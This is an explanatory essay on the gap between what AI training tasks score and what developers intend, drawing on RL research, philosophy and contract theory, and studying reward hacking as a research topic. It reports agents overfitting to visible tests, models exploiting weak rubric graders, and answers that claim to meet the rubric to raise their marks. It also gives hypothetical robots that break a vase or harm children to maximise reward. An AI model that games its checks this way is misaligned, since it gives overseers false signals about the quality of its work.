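# The coverage gap between a suite of scored tasks and a broad objective

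## What a task suite scores and what it leaves unscored

Developers of artificial intelligence train and test their systems on scored tasks, such as solving a mathematics problem with a known answer, repairing broken software so that it passes its tests, or filling in a spreadsheet. A scored task has fixed rules, a definite end, and a procedure by which a program or some other grader turns the result into a number. A task suite is the whole collection of scored tasks that a developer uses. The intended objective is what the developer wants from the system, whether or not any task measures it. It is broader than the suite and includes sound judgment, honesty when the facts are unclear, restraint where an action could harm somebody, and good effects over the long run. The coverage gap is the part of the intended objective that no task in the suite scores.

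A company might train a coding agent, a language model that can read files, run commands and edit code, to repair bugs, and score it only on whether the program passes its tests. The company would also like the agent to admit when it doubts its repair and to leave alone a server that belongs to somebody else, but neither behavior affects the score.

### From predicting text to earning a reward

A language model starts with pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next word or word fragment in a very large body of text. After this stage, it does little except continue text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) compares how two models respond to the unfinished sentence "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a pretrained model from Meta, answered George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an internet gambling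 law and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a finished assistant from the Allen Institute for AI, named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped.

Post-training, which is all the training that follows pretraining, makes that difference. In some of it, the model learns to imitate worked examples of good answers. Much of the rest is reinforcement learning, in which the model makes its own attempts, something assigns each attempt a number called the reward, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more probable. Lambert's simplest illustration is a thermostat that receives +1 whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. It learns by trial and error to switch the heater on when the room is cold. The reward does not depend on the fuel bill, so a thermostat that wastes fuel can score as well as an efficient one.

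For a language model, developers get the reward from two main sources. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people choose between pairs of answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices and uses those predictions to score new answers. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks the answer. *Tulu 3* (2024), the technical report on the assistant just mentioned, introduced RLVR, which keeps the RLHF objective but replaces the reward model with a verification function. A program takes little compute to run and always gives the same answer the same score. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, adds that the program is hard to exploit as long as passing the check is the same as reaching the goal. The coding agent meets that condition only partly.

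### One episode

The Qwen Team (2026), in *The Verification Horizon*, describe how they use GitHub, a site where programmers share code, to create bugs for the coding agent to practise on. They start with a pull request (a proposed change to a project) that the project has accepted and that refers to a reported problem. An automated pipeline separates the repair from the tests that came with it, restores the project to its broken state, and packs it into a container, a sealed-off software environment. A script runs the tests and returns pass or fail. Before any training, the pipeline checks that the script returns fail on the broken project and pass on the repaired one.

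The agent gets the bug report, searches the files, reproduces the fault, edits a couple of functions, tries the result, writes a closing message and stops. Then the scoring script runs. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, includes a minimal version of such a reward in under thirty lines of code. The reward is 1.0 if the test program finishes without an error and 0.0 otherwise, including when the program runs past a time limit.

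The training procedure samples several attempts at the same bug so that it can compare them. Suppose it samples eight and three pass. The average reward is 3/8, or 0.375, so each passing attempt scores 0.625 above the average and each failing one 0.375 below it. Common algorithms use these differences, usually after rescaling them, to make the steps in the passing attempts more probable and the steps in the failing ones less probable. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from that bug. According to Lambert, this is why many developers keep only problems that the starting model solves between 20 and 80 percent of the time. The procedure repeats this process over many bugs, often returning to the same one several times. Some developers add a KL penalty, which discourages the model from drifting away from its starting behaviour, though many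 have dropped it for long runs on checkable tasks.

### Why there are many small scores

A company can't directly score what it cares about, because no program can take a finished piece of work and return a number for its overall quality. The Qwen Team want a training signal that is easy to produce in bulk, faithful to what the user meant, and robust against a model that is getting better at exploiting it. They find that existing methods mostly achieve two of the three. Expert reviewers are faithful and hard to fool, but there are too few of them. Language models that act as judges are easy to use in bulk and follow the user's meaning fairly well, until a stronger model exploits their weaknesses. Tests are also easy to use in bulk and fairly robust, but they "cover only a thin layer of intent".

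Training also needs results that vary. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people in the business for the research institute Epoch AI. Several said that the model should succeed at a task at least 2 or 3 percent of the time, or once in 64 or 128 tries, and that a suite should include tasks of many difficulties. A developer can arrange this with small tasks. A score for the agent's effect on a company's software over five years would arrive only once, at the end of the five years.

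Developers buy and build tasks individually. Barber and Denain's interviewees said a task usually costs $200 to $2,000. One founder expected office work, such as filing reports and updating customer records, to grow fast because laboratories are guided by what is valuable and what they can quantify. Some developers also train separate specialist models for different kinds of work. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes twelve, including one for coding and one for office work, which the developers then merge into a single model. Lambert reports nine specialists for Kimi K3 and more than ten each for Nemotron 3 Ultra and DeepSeek V4.

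Training on a narrow set of scored tasks can improve performance on other scored tasks of the same general kind. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an openly documented training recipe, started with 10,000 artificial tool-use tasks and removed those that were faulty, too easy or too hard. Training on the remaining 2,000 or so raised scores on two separate tests of tool use by 7.8 and 9.8 points. Those tests could not show whether the training also improved candour or restraint.

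### Unscored aspects and unscored situations

The coverage gap has two parts. We can treat the score as a function R(x, y), where x is the agent's situation and y is what the agent does in it.

An unscored aspect is a feature of behaviour that occurs inside scored tasks but does not change the score. If two attempts y and y′ at the same bug differ only in that feature, then R(x, y) = R(x, y′). In one of the three passing attempts above, the agent might close by saying that the bug is fixed, while in another it might warn that it never managed to reproduce the fault on large files. Both attempts get 1.0, so the agent's willingness to admit doubt is an unscored aspect.

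An unscored situation is a kind of input or circumstance that no task in the suite contains. Here x itself is missing, and R has no value. Suppose a customer asks the trained agent to find out why a nightly upload fails. The fault is on a server that another firm runs, and the password is in a configuration file. The agent could log in and change the settings, or it could stop and ask. The agent may never have faced a situation like this in training. The Qwen Team, for instance, cut off network access for practice tasks that do not need it, so an agent working on those tasks cannot reach another firm's server.

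Tests leave many aspects of programming unscored because they examine only the final state of the code, not how it got there. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) observe in *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* that pass/fail rewards cannot separate attempts whose debugging differs widely in quality. The Qwen Team reviewed attempts by one of their own models and judged that 30 percent showed overfitting to the visible tests, meaning the agent tailored its repair to the checks it could see. About 52 percent of those attempts passed the tests, compared with 60 percent of attempts overall, and each pass earned full reward. Developers can choose to score more than test results. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey, lists security, readability and human preference among the aims that rewards for programming reflect. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) adds that being able to check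 correctness does not settle what to reward, or by how much.

Behavior that a score doesn't measure can still change a lot during training. Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, counted how many factual questions different versions of a model left unanswered. A grader that looks only for correct answers gives zero to both a wrong answer and an admission of ignorance, so the difference between them is unscored. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct left 2,492 questions unanswered. A version trained to imitate worked reasoning left 76, and one trained with reinforcement learning left 63, while accuracy on the questions that all of them attempted stayed near 17 percent. Nearly all of the drop had already occurred in the version trained only by imitation, so it can't be attributed to reinforcement learning. The count also includes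 every item without an extractable answer, and some of those may be formatting failures rather than admissions of ignorance. Unanswered questions also fell between DeepSeek's V3 and R1, from 480 to 81, but that result looked better because accuracy on shared questions rose from 27.5 to 34.6 percent and stated confidence matched accuracy more closely.

A coverage gap is different from a faulty score. *CodeMidas* (2026) cites research which found that the tests in SWE-bench, a well-known collection of bug-fixing tasks, had accepted incorrect repairs. Those tests were meant to measure correctness but measured it badly. Better tests would fix that fault but would still leave the agent's candour unscored.

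The two parts of the gap also need different fixes. An unscored aspect is present in every episode, so developers can look for it in the records, and training may change it by accident. To score it, they must change the grader. An unscored situation never happened, so it left no records, and developers must write a new task for it. The new task may not be enough. If the company builds an exercise that includes another firm's server but scores only whether the upload works, the suite now includes the situation, but respect for the other firm's property is an unscored aspect of it.

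### A gap in training and a gap in testing

Developers use different suites of tasks for training and for testing. An employee of one firm that builds practice environments told Barber and Denain that requests for training outnumber requests for benchmarking (testing a model to compare or track it) by perhaps ten or twenty to one. If the training suite leaves out some behaviour, no reward acts on it directly, and if the testing suite also leaves it out, the developer does not find out what the behaviour is.

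Testing and training can each occur without the other. While training on tool use, *Rufus-Air* monitored benchmarks for signs of decline in mathematics, science and instruction-following, which it was not training at that stage. The coding company could test candour in the same way by planting bugs that the agent cannot fully repair and reading its closing messages, while keeping the results out of the reward. It is just as easy to train a behaviour without testing it. Lambert notes that DeepSeek R1 and Magistral received a small reward for not switching languages in the middle of their reasoning. A mathematics benchmark that checks only the final number would not reveal whether that reward had worked.

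A study by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, shows how much tests can miss. METR asked four maintainers of three software projects to review 296 AI-written contributions, as The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* reports. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) concludes that the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the contributions that passed the tests, even after allowing for the maintainers' own inconsistency. METR does not read the result as a fixed limit on ability, because the agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and could not revise their work after comments, as a human contributor would. The result is also not a clean measure of the coverage gap, since a maintainer can reject code for being wrong as well as for being unreadable. OpenAI's *Separating signal from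 noise* observes that tests taken from pull requests sometimes have the opposite fault of being too strict, because their authors wrote them to confirm one particular change.

More testing of the same kind does not close a testing gap. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) argue that developers must test explicitly for any required behaviour that ordinary evaluation does not guarantee. By ordinary evaluation, they mean testing on new examples from the same source as the training data. For the coding agent, that would mean more bugs with more tests, none of them involving another firm's server.

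### Two questions about the gap

One question is which of the things developers want go unscored, and whether that is because nobody has yet written the right grader or because no grader could score them. The other is what determines a system's behaviour where it isn't scored.

There are four main explanations for how an agent behaves in situations the suite doesn't score. The behaviour may carry over from neighbouring scored tasks, so that the agent treats a stranger's server much as it learned to treat the files in its practice containers. It may come from pretraining, so that the agent does what its store of human text made likely before it received any reward. Training may also leave the behaviour undetermined, which D'Amour and colleagues call underspecification. Models with equally high scores then behave differently elsewhere because of something as arbitrary as the seed, the random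 number that fixes the chance elements of a training run. Or training for a higher score may, as a side effect, erode good behaviour that the score does not protect. More than one of these explanations can apply to the same agent. For example, its candour about a doubtful repair might depend on the pressure to pass tests, and its conduct on another firm's server on what it picked up in pretraining.

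## The case that judgment, honesty, restraint and long-term effects resist scoring

Four things that developers want from AI systems are hard to measure with scored tasks. Good judgment has no answer key. Honesty about unclear facts is hard to grade because the grader cannot check the claim. Restraint concerns harm that the task's rules do not cover, and it often means doing nothing. Long-term effects appear after the task has been scored. Most of the arguments for this view come from philosophy, economics and law. They usually concern people, and they rely more on reasoning and examples than on experiments.

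### Judgment has no answer key

Suppose a team leader asks an assistant to write a note about a report that two employees produced together. Anna did nearly all the work. Ben has had a hard year and would be hurt to see that in writing. If managers will use the note to decide on a promotion, it should make clear who did what, because Anna's claim to the credit matters most. If the note is going on a card for the team's summer party, Ben's feelings probably matter more, and a list of contributions would be petty. A grader that applied only "spare people's feelings" or only "state contributions accurately" would misjudge one of these notes. A longer rule could cover both, but it would need another exception if Anna had asked to share the credit.

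In *Virtue and Reason*, the philosopher John McDowell (1979) argues that a person who is merely gentle with other people's feelings will sometimes act wrongly, because what matters in some cases is somebody's rights. A truly kind person must therefore be able to tell when fairness should decide the matter. Since any of the virtues can bear on the same situation, McDowell concludes that they are all aspects of a single ability to recognise what a situation requires. He takes this view from Aristotle, who used the term "practical wisdom" for good judgment about how to act.

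McDowell thinks this ability doesn't consist of knowing general principles and deducing from them what to do. He follows Aristotle in holding that the best generalisations about how to behave are true only for the most part. However carefully someone writes a moral code, applying it mechanically will sometimes strike them as wrong, even though they haven't changed their mind about anything. Nor can anyone rank all their concerns in advance. A person who misses a pleasant party to comfort a friend does so because the friend's trouble stands out as the fact that matters, not because they consulted a ranking of friendship and fun.

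McDowell uses an example from Ludwig Wittgenstein to answer the objection that consistent behaviour must follow a rule, even if nobody has written it down. A pupil learns to add 2 and continues the series correctly as far as 1,000, then writes 1,004 and 1,008. What he wrote up to 1,000 fits both the rule his teacher had in mind and whatever he is doing now. Even in arithmetic, where a formula exists, people agree on how to continue because they share a sense of what counts as going on in the same way. Moral judgment depends on the same kind of shared sense. McDowell sees no reason to conclude from this that moral judgment is arbitrary or must follow a hidden formula.

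A script that checks results and a list of criteria that a grader applies mechanically are both codes of the kind McDowell had in mind. If he is right, no such code will score judgment correctly in every case. But a grader might still learn to do so from examples. McDowell says that pupils see a few instances, hear some talk about why each was the thing to do, and then handle new ones without further advice. His conclusion also doesn't rule out a model trained on thousands of expert verdicts, because such a model isn't applying a written rule either.

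However, McDowell adds that this kind of teaching relies on a common human nature and shared forms of life. A language model has read a great deal of human writing but has not lived a human life, and his argument does not settle whether the writing is enough. Like the pupil who writes 1,004, a grader could agree with the experts on every training example and disagree with them on the next case.

Written principles are still useful on this account, since a generalisation that mostly holds will usually give the right answer. The philosophical paper *Virtues and rules* calls the debate between defenders of rules and defenders of virtue over-polarised. A rubric (a written list of grading criteria) might score most ordinary notes about Anna and Ben correctly. Its mistakes would fall in the unusual cases, where a developer most needs the assistant to use its own judgment.

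### Honesty when the grader does not know the answer

A shop owner gives an assistant her sales records and asks why sales fell in March. She raised her prices on the first of the month, and the council closed the nearest road the same week, so the records can't separate the two causes. The assistant could say that the price rise drove customers away, or it could say that either cause might be responsible and that the figures for April, when the road reopens, should help to decide. The cautious answer is the honest one, but a grader that doesn't know the real cause can't mark the confident answer wrong. The grader could instead check each answer against the records, but to do that well it would have to analyse them at least as carefully as the assistant did. A hurried grader may prefer the answer that sounds definite.

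An answer can also be true without being honest. If an assistant blamed the price rise without good grounds and turned out to be right, it was only lucky. Honesty depends on whether an assistant's statements fit what it has reason to believe, so even a perfect fact-check would not measure it. Scoring rules that reward well-judged confidence can help over many answers, as long as someone eventually learns which answers were true.

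*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) describes a similar case from economics. A garage can easily count the repairs a mechanic completes, but it can't easily tell whether his diagnoses are reliable. Suppose the garage pays for each repair, and 100 cars come in with the same noise. Sixty need a new bearing, and the other 40 would run safely without one. An honest mechanic completes 60 repairs. One who tells every customer to buy a bearing completes 100, and all 100 cars leave in good order, so he looks like the better worker in the garage's records.

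Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield draw on the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, who studied jobs in which an employer can measure only some of the tasks. The best contract may tie pay less closely to the measurable work, because strong incentives there draw effort away from everything else. In their example, a teacher on a fixed salary has less reason to teach to the test than one whose pay depends on pupils' scores. By the same reasoning, a developer who can't score honesty might do better to weaken the reward for finished tasks.

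This lesson applies to some kinds of AI training better than to others. The dishonest mechanic raises his count by lying, so the payment scheme rewards dishonesty. A coding agent whose repair has already passed its tests gains nothing by overstating its confidence in the closing message, and admitting a doubt takes almost no effort. In that case, the reward doesn't score honesty, but it doesn't discourage it either.

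### Restraint and the unwritten terms of a contract

For restraint, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield borrow an example from earlier work on AI safety. A robot learns to carry boxes across an empty room and earns a reward for each box it delivers. After training, somebody leaves a vase of water in its path. Suppose the robot can deliver 60 boxes an hour by going straight ahead and 50 by going around. It loses no reward for breaking the vase, so it goes straight ahead.

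The designer can add a penalty for breaking vases, but that addresses only one kind of harm. A general penalty for changing the surroundings would be broader, but it would also penalize moving the boxes. It would be wrong in some cases, too. If the boxes contain equipment that doctors urgently need for injured patients, nobody would care about the vase. But if the vase is sacred, the patients might believe that breaking it would make their recovery less likely. Scoring restraint therefore also requires judgment about which facts matter in each case.

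In *Reward is not enough*, Vacslav Glukhov (2022) raises a related objection to a proposal by four other AI researchers. They suggested that a kitchen robot rewarded only for cleanliness would have to develop perception, language and the social skill to encourage children to make less mess. Glukhov replies that the robot could also maximise cleanliness by destroying the sources of mess, including the children. He accepts that a designer can build prohibitions into the reward, but somebody has to bring them in from outside the task and check them again whenever the family gets a parakeet or has a baby. He considers it absurd to hope that the robot would learn by trial and error not to kill.

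Restraint also gives a grader little evidence to score. Suppose a coding agent finds the password to another firm's server, doesn't use it, and asks what to do. The server is unchanged, as it would be if the agent had never opened the file containing the password. A score based on the server's final state would be the same in both cases, although the agent showed restraint only in the first.

A human mover would walk around the vase even if her contract mentioned only a payment per box. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield explain why with the theory of incomplete contracts. A complete contingent contract would specify the reward for every action in every possible state of the world. People usually can't write one, because they don't foresee everything, working out and drafting more terms takes effort, and some facts can't be described clearly or proved to a court. Even a simple agreement to deliver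 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 doesn't cover a hurricane that destroys the crop. Sometimes people leave gaps on purpose, expecting to renegotiate once they know more. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that reward functions have gaps for similar reasons, and that misspecified rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

Among people, law and custom fill the gaps in a contract. The mover's contract includes implied terms, and if she breaks the vase, she may have to pay for it, lose her job or her reputation, or feel ashamed. She can also work out which duties her contract does not imply, such as finishing the job after the client has locked her out. The robot has only the reward for each box. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust solution will have to draw on norms from outside the reward. They want systems that can predict what a community would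 condemn and count that against an action. They consider writing all of a community's norms into the system as impossible as writing a complete contract.

This proposal requires a system to predict what people would condemn and to act on that prediction. Language models have made the prediction much easier. A model trained on a vast amount of human text can often predict that people would mind about the vase, which the box-carrying robot could not do. But the prediction may not change what the model does. The human mover acts on it because of penalties and shame.

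The comparison between rewards and contracts also has limits. *Learning from Learning Machines* (2020), which discusses it, notes that some theorists treat contracts as tools for control and others as tools for coordination. A reward function looks like a tool for control, but it does less to coordinate because the developer writes it alone and the system cannot ask what an unclear term means.

### Effects that arrive after the score

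A student asks an assistant for help with her algebra homework. The assistant can write out the solutions, which will get her full marks tomorrow, or give her hints, in which case she will work for an hour and get two answers wrong but may learn more. A score based on the homework favours writing out the solutions, but her parents care about how much algebra she will know in June. If the developer waits for the June exam instead and she gets 70, the developer still won't know how much the assistant helped, because nobody can observe what she would have got with the other kind of help.

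The developer could learn more from a trial that randomly gives solutions to 500 students and hints to another 500. If later scores averaged 66 with solutions and 71 with hints, hints would appear to raise scores by about five points more than solutions, give or take the trial's error. That result would score a general way of helping, but it wouldn't show which individual conversations helped. The trial would also take months, and by then the developer might have replaced the model. Simulating the later scores would be faster, but the developer would then be scoring the model on a forecast of how students would do.

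Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of social networks, where research suggests that tuning a system to attract clicks can damage people's long-term engagement, as Facebook has acknowledged. They suggest that designers explore basing a system's rewards on wider business results, such as the size of the network or the amount of bad publicity. Economists would call this selling the firm to the agent, because an owner bears all the consequences of a decision. However, those results also arrive late, and so many other things affect them that it would be hard to trace any of them to one choice by the system.

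Even after measuring the results, somebody has to decide how much they count. *Objectivity Laundering*, an excerpt from the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's 2026 book *The Score*, illustrates this with the discount rate, which sets how much less a future gain is worth than a present one. Investing $1,000 in a chocolate factory to get $1,100 next year is worthwhile at a discount rate of 5 percent but not at 20 percent, and no measurement can show which rate is right.

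Nguyen also describes a 1948 analysis for national parks in the United States that valued each visitor's day of recreation at 12.5 cents. The calculations that followed looked objective, but they depended on someone's decision about what natural beauty is worth. A developer who combined homework marks and exam results into one reward would likewise have to decide how much weight to give each.

### Clear scores can displace unclear aims

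Nguyen's larger subject is how scores affect the people who use them. According to Henderson's *The games we want to be playing*, the central question of *The Score* is why mechanical scoring brings joy in games but drains the life out of institutions. Games appeal partly because their values are clear. In a game, Nguyen says, "we know exactly what we're supposed to be doing" (quoted by the games writer W. Eric Martin, 2026). A task suite offers developers similar clarity, because they can see which of two models scored higher without agreeing on what good judgment is.

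That clarity can change what people aim for. *Value Capture* (Nguyen, 2024) describes how a person or group with rich or still-forming values can adopt a simplified version of them, often a number from an institution, and let it dominate their decisions without adapting it. Nguyen's first example is a couple on holiday who refused to go to the opera because it would not add enough steps to their fitness trackers.

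His main evidence comes from the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder, who studied rankings of American law schools. Before the rankings, schools pursued different missions, such as academic research or serving nearby poor communities, and applicants had to think about what they wanted from a legal education. Afterwards, most schools reorganised around the ranking formula, and most applicants seemed to want the highest-ranked school for its own sake.

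The schools were partly responding to incentives, since a lower rank led to fewer donations and less interest from students. The United Nations' Human Development Index, which ranks countries by quality of life, is a cleaner example because no concrete reward depended on it. The UN published the index with a long report that called the ranking a gross oversimplification. According to the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry, whose account Nguyen uses, governments largely ignored the report and worked to raise their rank.

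People can use a simplified measure without value capture. Nguyen doesn't count it as value capture when someone tracks her steps for a few months, asks whether she feels any healthier, and changes her target if she doesn't. When he took up rock climbing himself, he tried to master harder and harder climbs and was miserable, so he began looking for elegant climbs instead and enjoyed himself. He learned that his first goal was the wrong one by pursuing it. The rules of a scored task are fixed, so a system in training can't revise its target this way, and the developer has to do it.

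A developer risks what Nguyen calls application capture, in which people keep describing their values in the same words but use a metric to settle what the words mean in practice. A laboratory might say that it wants an honest and careful agent, yet choose between two versions by their test results alone. Over time its staff could stop noticing the coverage gap. This account fits laboratories better than the models they train, because it assumes that those affected already have richer values or are working them out. Applying it to a model requires the further claim that the model has such values for a score to replace.

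### Capturing a value and tracking it

"No score captures this fully" does not imply "no score tracks this". Let R(x, y) be the score, as before, and let V(x, y) be how good the behaviour really is. The score captures V fully if it orders every pair of behaviours correctly, so that R(x, y) is greater than R(x, y′) exactly when V(x, y) is greater than V(x, y′). A single exception would show that it doesn't. The score tracks V if better behaviour usually gets a higher score, even if there are many exceptions.

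The legal age of adulthood is an example of tracking. Henderson points out in *Score-Keeping and Convergence* that an age limit of 18 gives everyone the same answer about who is an adult, while looser principles lead people to different answers. Some 17-year-olds are more mature than some 19-year-olds, so the rule doesn't capture maturity, but it tracks maturity well enough to be useful, and nobody has to argue about each case.

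McDowell's argument and the examples of the vase and the kitchen robot all rely on exceptions. Exceptions are good evidence that scores can't fully capture these qualities, but weak evidence that scores can't track them. Nguyen accepts that rough measures can be useful. He thinks large-scale measurement works best for things that stay stable across contexts, that people can count mechanically, and that involve no decision about values. Antibiotics fit because they work in most human bodies and a laboratory can check whether the bacteria have gone. Health measures such as lifespan are useful across a population, but they leave out much of what individuals care about.

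Health also raises a problem for the definition of tracking, because it may have no single V to track. A sprinter may accept pain in old age for a chance at an Olympic medal, while somebody else mainly wants to keep walking without pain. Nguyen, following the philosopher Elizabeth Barnes, concludes that what counts as a healthy knee depends partly on what its owner wants to do with it. A developer who wants to score how helpful an assistant is to everyone faces the same difficulty, because somebody must first decide whose interests count and how much.

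A rough score may be good enough for comparing two finished models, but training needs a score that tracks the value more closely. Training searches for whatever behaviour scores highest, which may include behaviour that scores well but lacks the value. Nguyen describes something similar in the wine trade. Professional tasters want stable results, so they score wine without food, because a wine that is wonderful with roast chicken may be dull with steak. High scores sell wine, so many producers began to make wines with big flavours that impress tasters but usually do little for a meal. The scores may now track what people enjoy at dinner less closely than they once did.

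### Hard in principle or only costly

Nguyen (2024) observes in *The Limits of Data* that people often call something intangible when they only mean that it is hard to quantify with the tools their institutions have. The reasons Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give for incomplete contracts include both difficulties that more resources would ease and difficulties that they wouldn't. A developer with more time and money could foresee more situations and write more tasks, but more money won't help if no grader can verify a fact.

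Of the four qualities, honesty is the one that is hard to score mainly because checking it is expensive. A developer can write questions that it knows the answers to but for which the assistant has only partial evidence. For example, it could generate sales records from a known cause and ask the assistant to identify that cause. Similarly, a garage could take apart a sample of the bearings its mechanics replaced to check whether they needed replacing. There will still be questions whose answers nobody ever learns. An assistant might also be honest only when it expects a check, and then its answers to checkable questions would be a poor guide to its answers to the others.

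A developer can score the long-term effects of a general way of acting, but not those of a single action. Nobody can observe what would have happened to the same student if the assistant had acted differently, so the effect of a single conversation cannot be measured, even in principle. The average effect over many students can be measured, but this takes resources, mainly time. The developer has to decide how much weight to give that average and defend the decision.

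If McDowell is right, judgment is hard in principle to score with written rules, but the only obstacle to scoring it with people, or with graders that have learned from people, may be cost. Experts can read the note about Anna and Ben and say whether it got the important things right. Their time is expensive, though, and sometimes they will still disagree after hearing all the arguments. The developer then has no agreed verdict with which to train or check a grader.

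The case that scoring is hard in principle is strongest for restraint, because a finite suite can't cover every situation that calls for it. Developers can practically test for each harm they foresee by adding a task, such as one that puts a robot near a vase or gives an agent access to a stranger's password. But there is no complete list of the things a capable system could damage, and the list gets longer as the system gains new abilities and people use it in new places.

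## The case that rubrics, graders and better scoring rules can capture them

A pass-or-fail test gives a crude score, and much of the coverage gap may exist because developers have not yet built finer scoring methods. On this view, a score only has to track judgment or honesty closely enough to be useful for training.

### How a written answer becomes a reward

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained models on open-ended medical and scientific questions. One question is how much sodium bicarbonate a 65 kg man with dangerously acidic blood should receive in the first four hours. The usual formula gives 780 units, but the reference answer is about 150, because correcting the acidity too quickly is also dangerous.

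A language model writes a rubric based on the question and the reference answer, in this case with seven criteria. Two are essential: using the right formula and recommending about 150 units. Three are important: explaining why the first dose is only partial, showing the calculation before adjusting it for safety, and using the patient's own figures. One is optional, and the last is a pitfall, giving the full dose without mentioning the risk.

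The model in training then writes 16 answers, and another model, the judge, decides which criteria each answer meets. The reward is the weight of the criteria met, divided by the total weight:

r(x, y) = Σ wⱼcⱼ(x, y) / Σ wⱼ

Here cⱼ is 1 if answer y meets criterion j and 0 if it doesn't, and wⱼ is the weight of that criterion. Gunjal and colleagues set the weights at 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall, so the weights in this example add up to 5.3. An answer that meets every criterion scores 1. An answer that applies the formula correctly and uses the patient's figures, but recommends all 780 units, meets criteria worth 1.7 and scores 1.7/5.3, or 0.32. The training procedure compares the 16 rewards as it compares attempts to fix a bug, so the dangerous answer becomes less probable if the others score higher.

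Gunjal and colleagues also gave the judge the whole rubric and asked for a single mark out of ten. Training with these marks raised scores by up to 31 percent on HealthBench, a collection of medical conversations, and by 7 percent on a multiple-choice science test, compared with training on marks given without a rubric. GPT-4o-mini both gave the training rewards and marked the HealthBench answers, so part of the 31 percent may come from learning to produce answers that GPT-4o-mini marks highly. The smaller gain on the science test is more convincing because that test has an answer key.

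Rubrics written for each question did better than a fixed list of general criteria, such as being concise and correct. McDowell would have expected this, since he argues against general codes. A rubric for one question is closer to the verdict of someone who has looked at the case. For the note about Anna and Ben, the promotion rubric could give most weight to who did the work and the party rubric to tact, but whoever writes them still needs the judgment to tell the cases apart.

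Developers can also combine rubrics with tests. The company with the coding agent could keep its tests and add a criterion requiring the closing message to mention any fault the agent failed to reproduce. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes work in which combining checkable and rubric rewards worked better than using either alone.

### How well model graders agree with experts

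HealthBench is the best-known test of whether a model can apply experts' criteria. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that it contains 5,000 health conversations and that 262 physicians with experience across 60 countries helped develop it. The physicians wrote about 48,000 criteria, and a language model grades answers against them. The developers tested the model's grading by comparing it with physicians' grading of the same answers.

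They measured agreement with macro-F1. For each verdict, "met" or "not met", F1 combines the share of the grader's verdicts that physicians agreed with and the share of the physicians' verdicts that the grader reproduced. Macro-F1 is the average of the two F1 scores. *ClinConsensus* (2026) explains that this gives both verdicts equal importance even when one is much more common. In HealthBench, physicians marked 77 percent of cases as met, so a grader that always said "met" would agree with them 77 percent of the time, but its macro-F1 would be about 0.44.

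*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that GPT-4.1 scored 0.709 as a grader. That is far from perfect, but the physicians also disagreed with one another in 22.5 percent of cases. In a direct comparison on a small subset, *JHealthBench-L* (2026) found that graders scored 0.667 to 0.674 against physicians, while the physicians scored 0.728 against each other. On this evidence, a model grader is slightly worse than a second doctor, though it is much cheaper.

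Disagreement among experts limits what any grader can learn from them. Borgohain and Mariathas looked for its causes in 60,896 verdicts. Differences in strictness between physicians accounted for only 2.4 percent of the variation in verdicts. When the conversation lacked context or had ambiguous wording, the odds of disagreement more than doubled, while genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. That is encouraging for the engineering view, because developers can supply missing context. But missing context explained only about 3 percent of the variation in disagreement, and most of the rest remains unexplained.

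### A grader for measuring and a grader for rewarding

A model in training drifts towards whatever its grader overrates, so a grader that is accurate enough for measurement can still be unsafe to use as a reward. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a grader's score as true quality plus bias plus noise. Noise tends to average out over many answers, but bias doesn't, because a model can learn to write what the grader is biased towards.

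*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) measures the effect of grader strength by training the same model with a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three leading models checked the graders' verdicts without affecting the reward. GPT-4o-mini seemed adequate before training, when it agreed with the panel on 82.9 percent of medical criteria and wrongly gave credit in 10.3 percent of its verdicts.

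Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria that the grader had begun to credit since the previous checkpoint. With the weak grader, all three members of a panel rejected 39 percent of these new medical credits at first and 65 percent by the end. With the stronger grader, the figure stayed between 15 and 21 percent. On HealthBench, the model trained with the weak grader peaked at 0.293 and then lost a quarter of its gain, while the one trained with the stronger grader reached 0.316 and was still improving when training ended.

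The grader often credited a criterion when the answer met only half of it. In the bicarbonate example, one important criterion requires the calculation and then a safety adjustment. A lenient grader that credited the calculation alone would raise the dangerous answer's reward from 0.32 to 0.45. *MetaRubric* (2026) found that judges gave high marks for information that was entirely absent. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), some answers claimed to be correct or to satisfy the rubric. When a judge regraded those answers with instructions not to reward the claims alone, their average score fell from 0.83 to 0.42.

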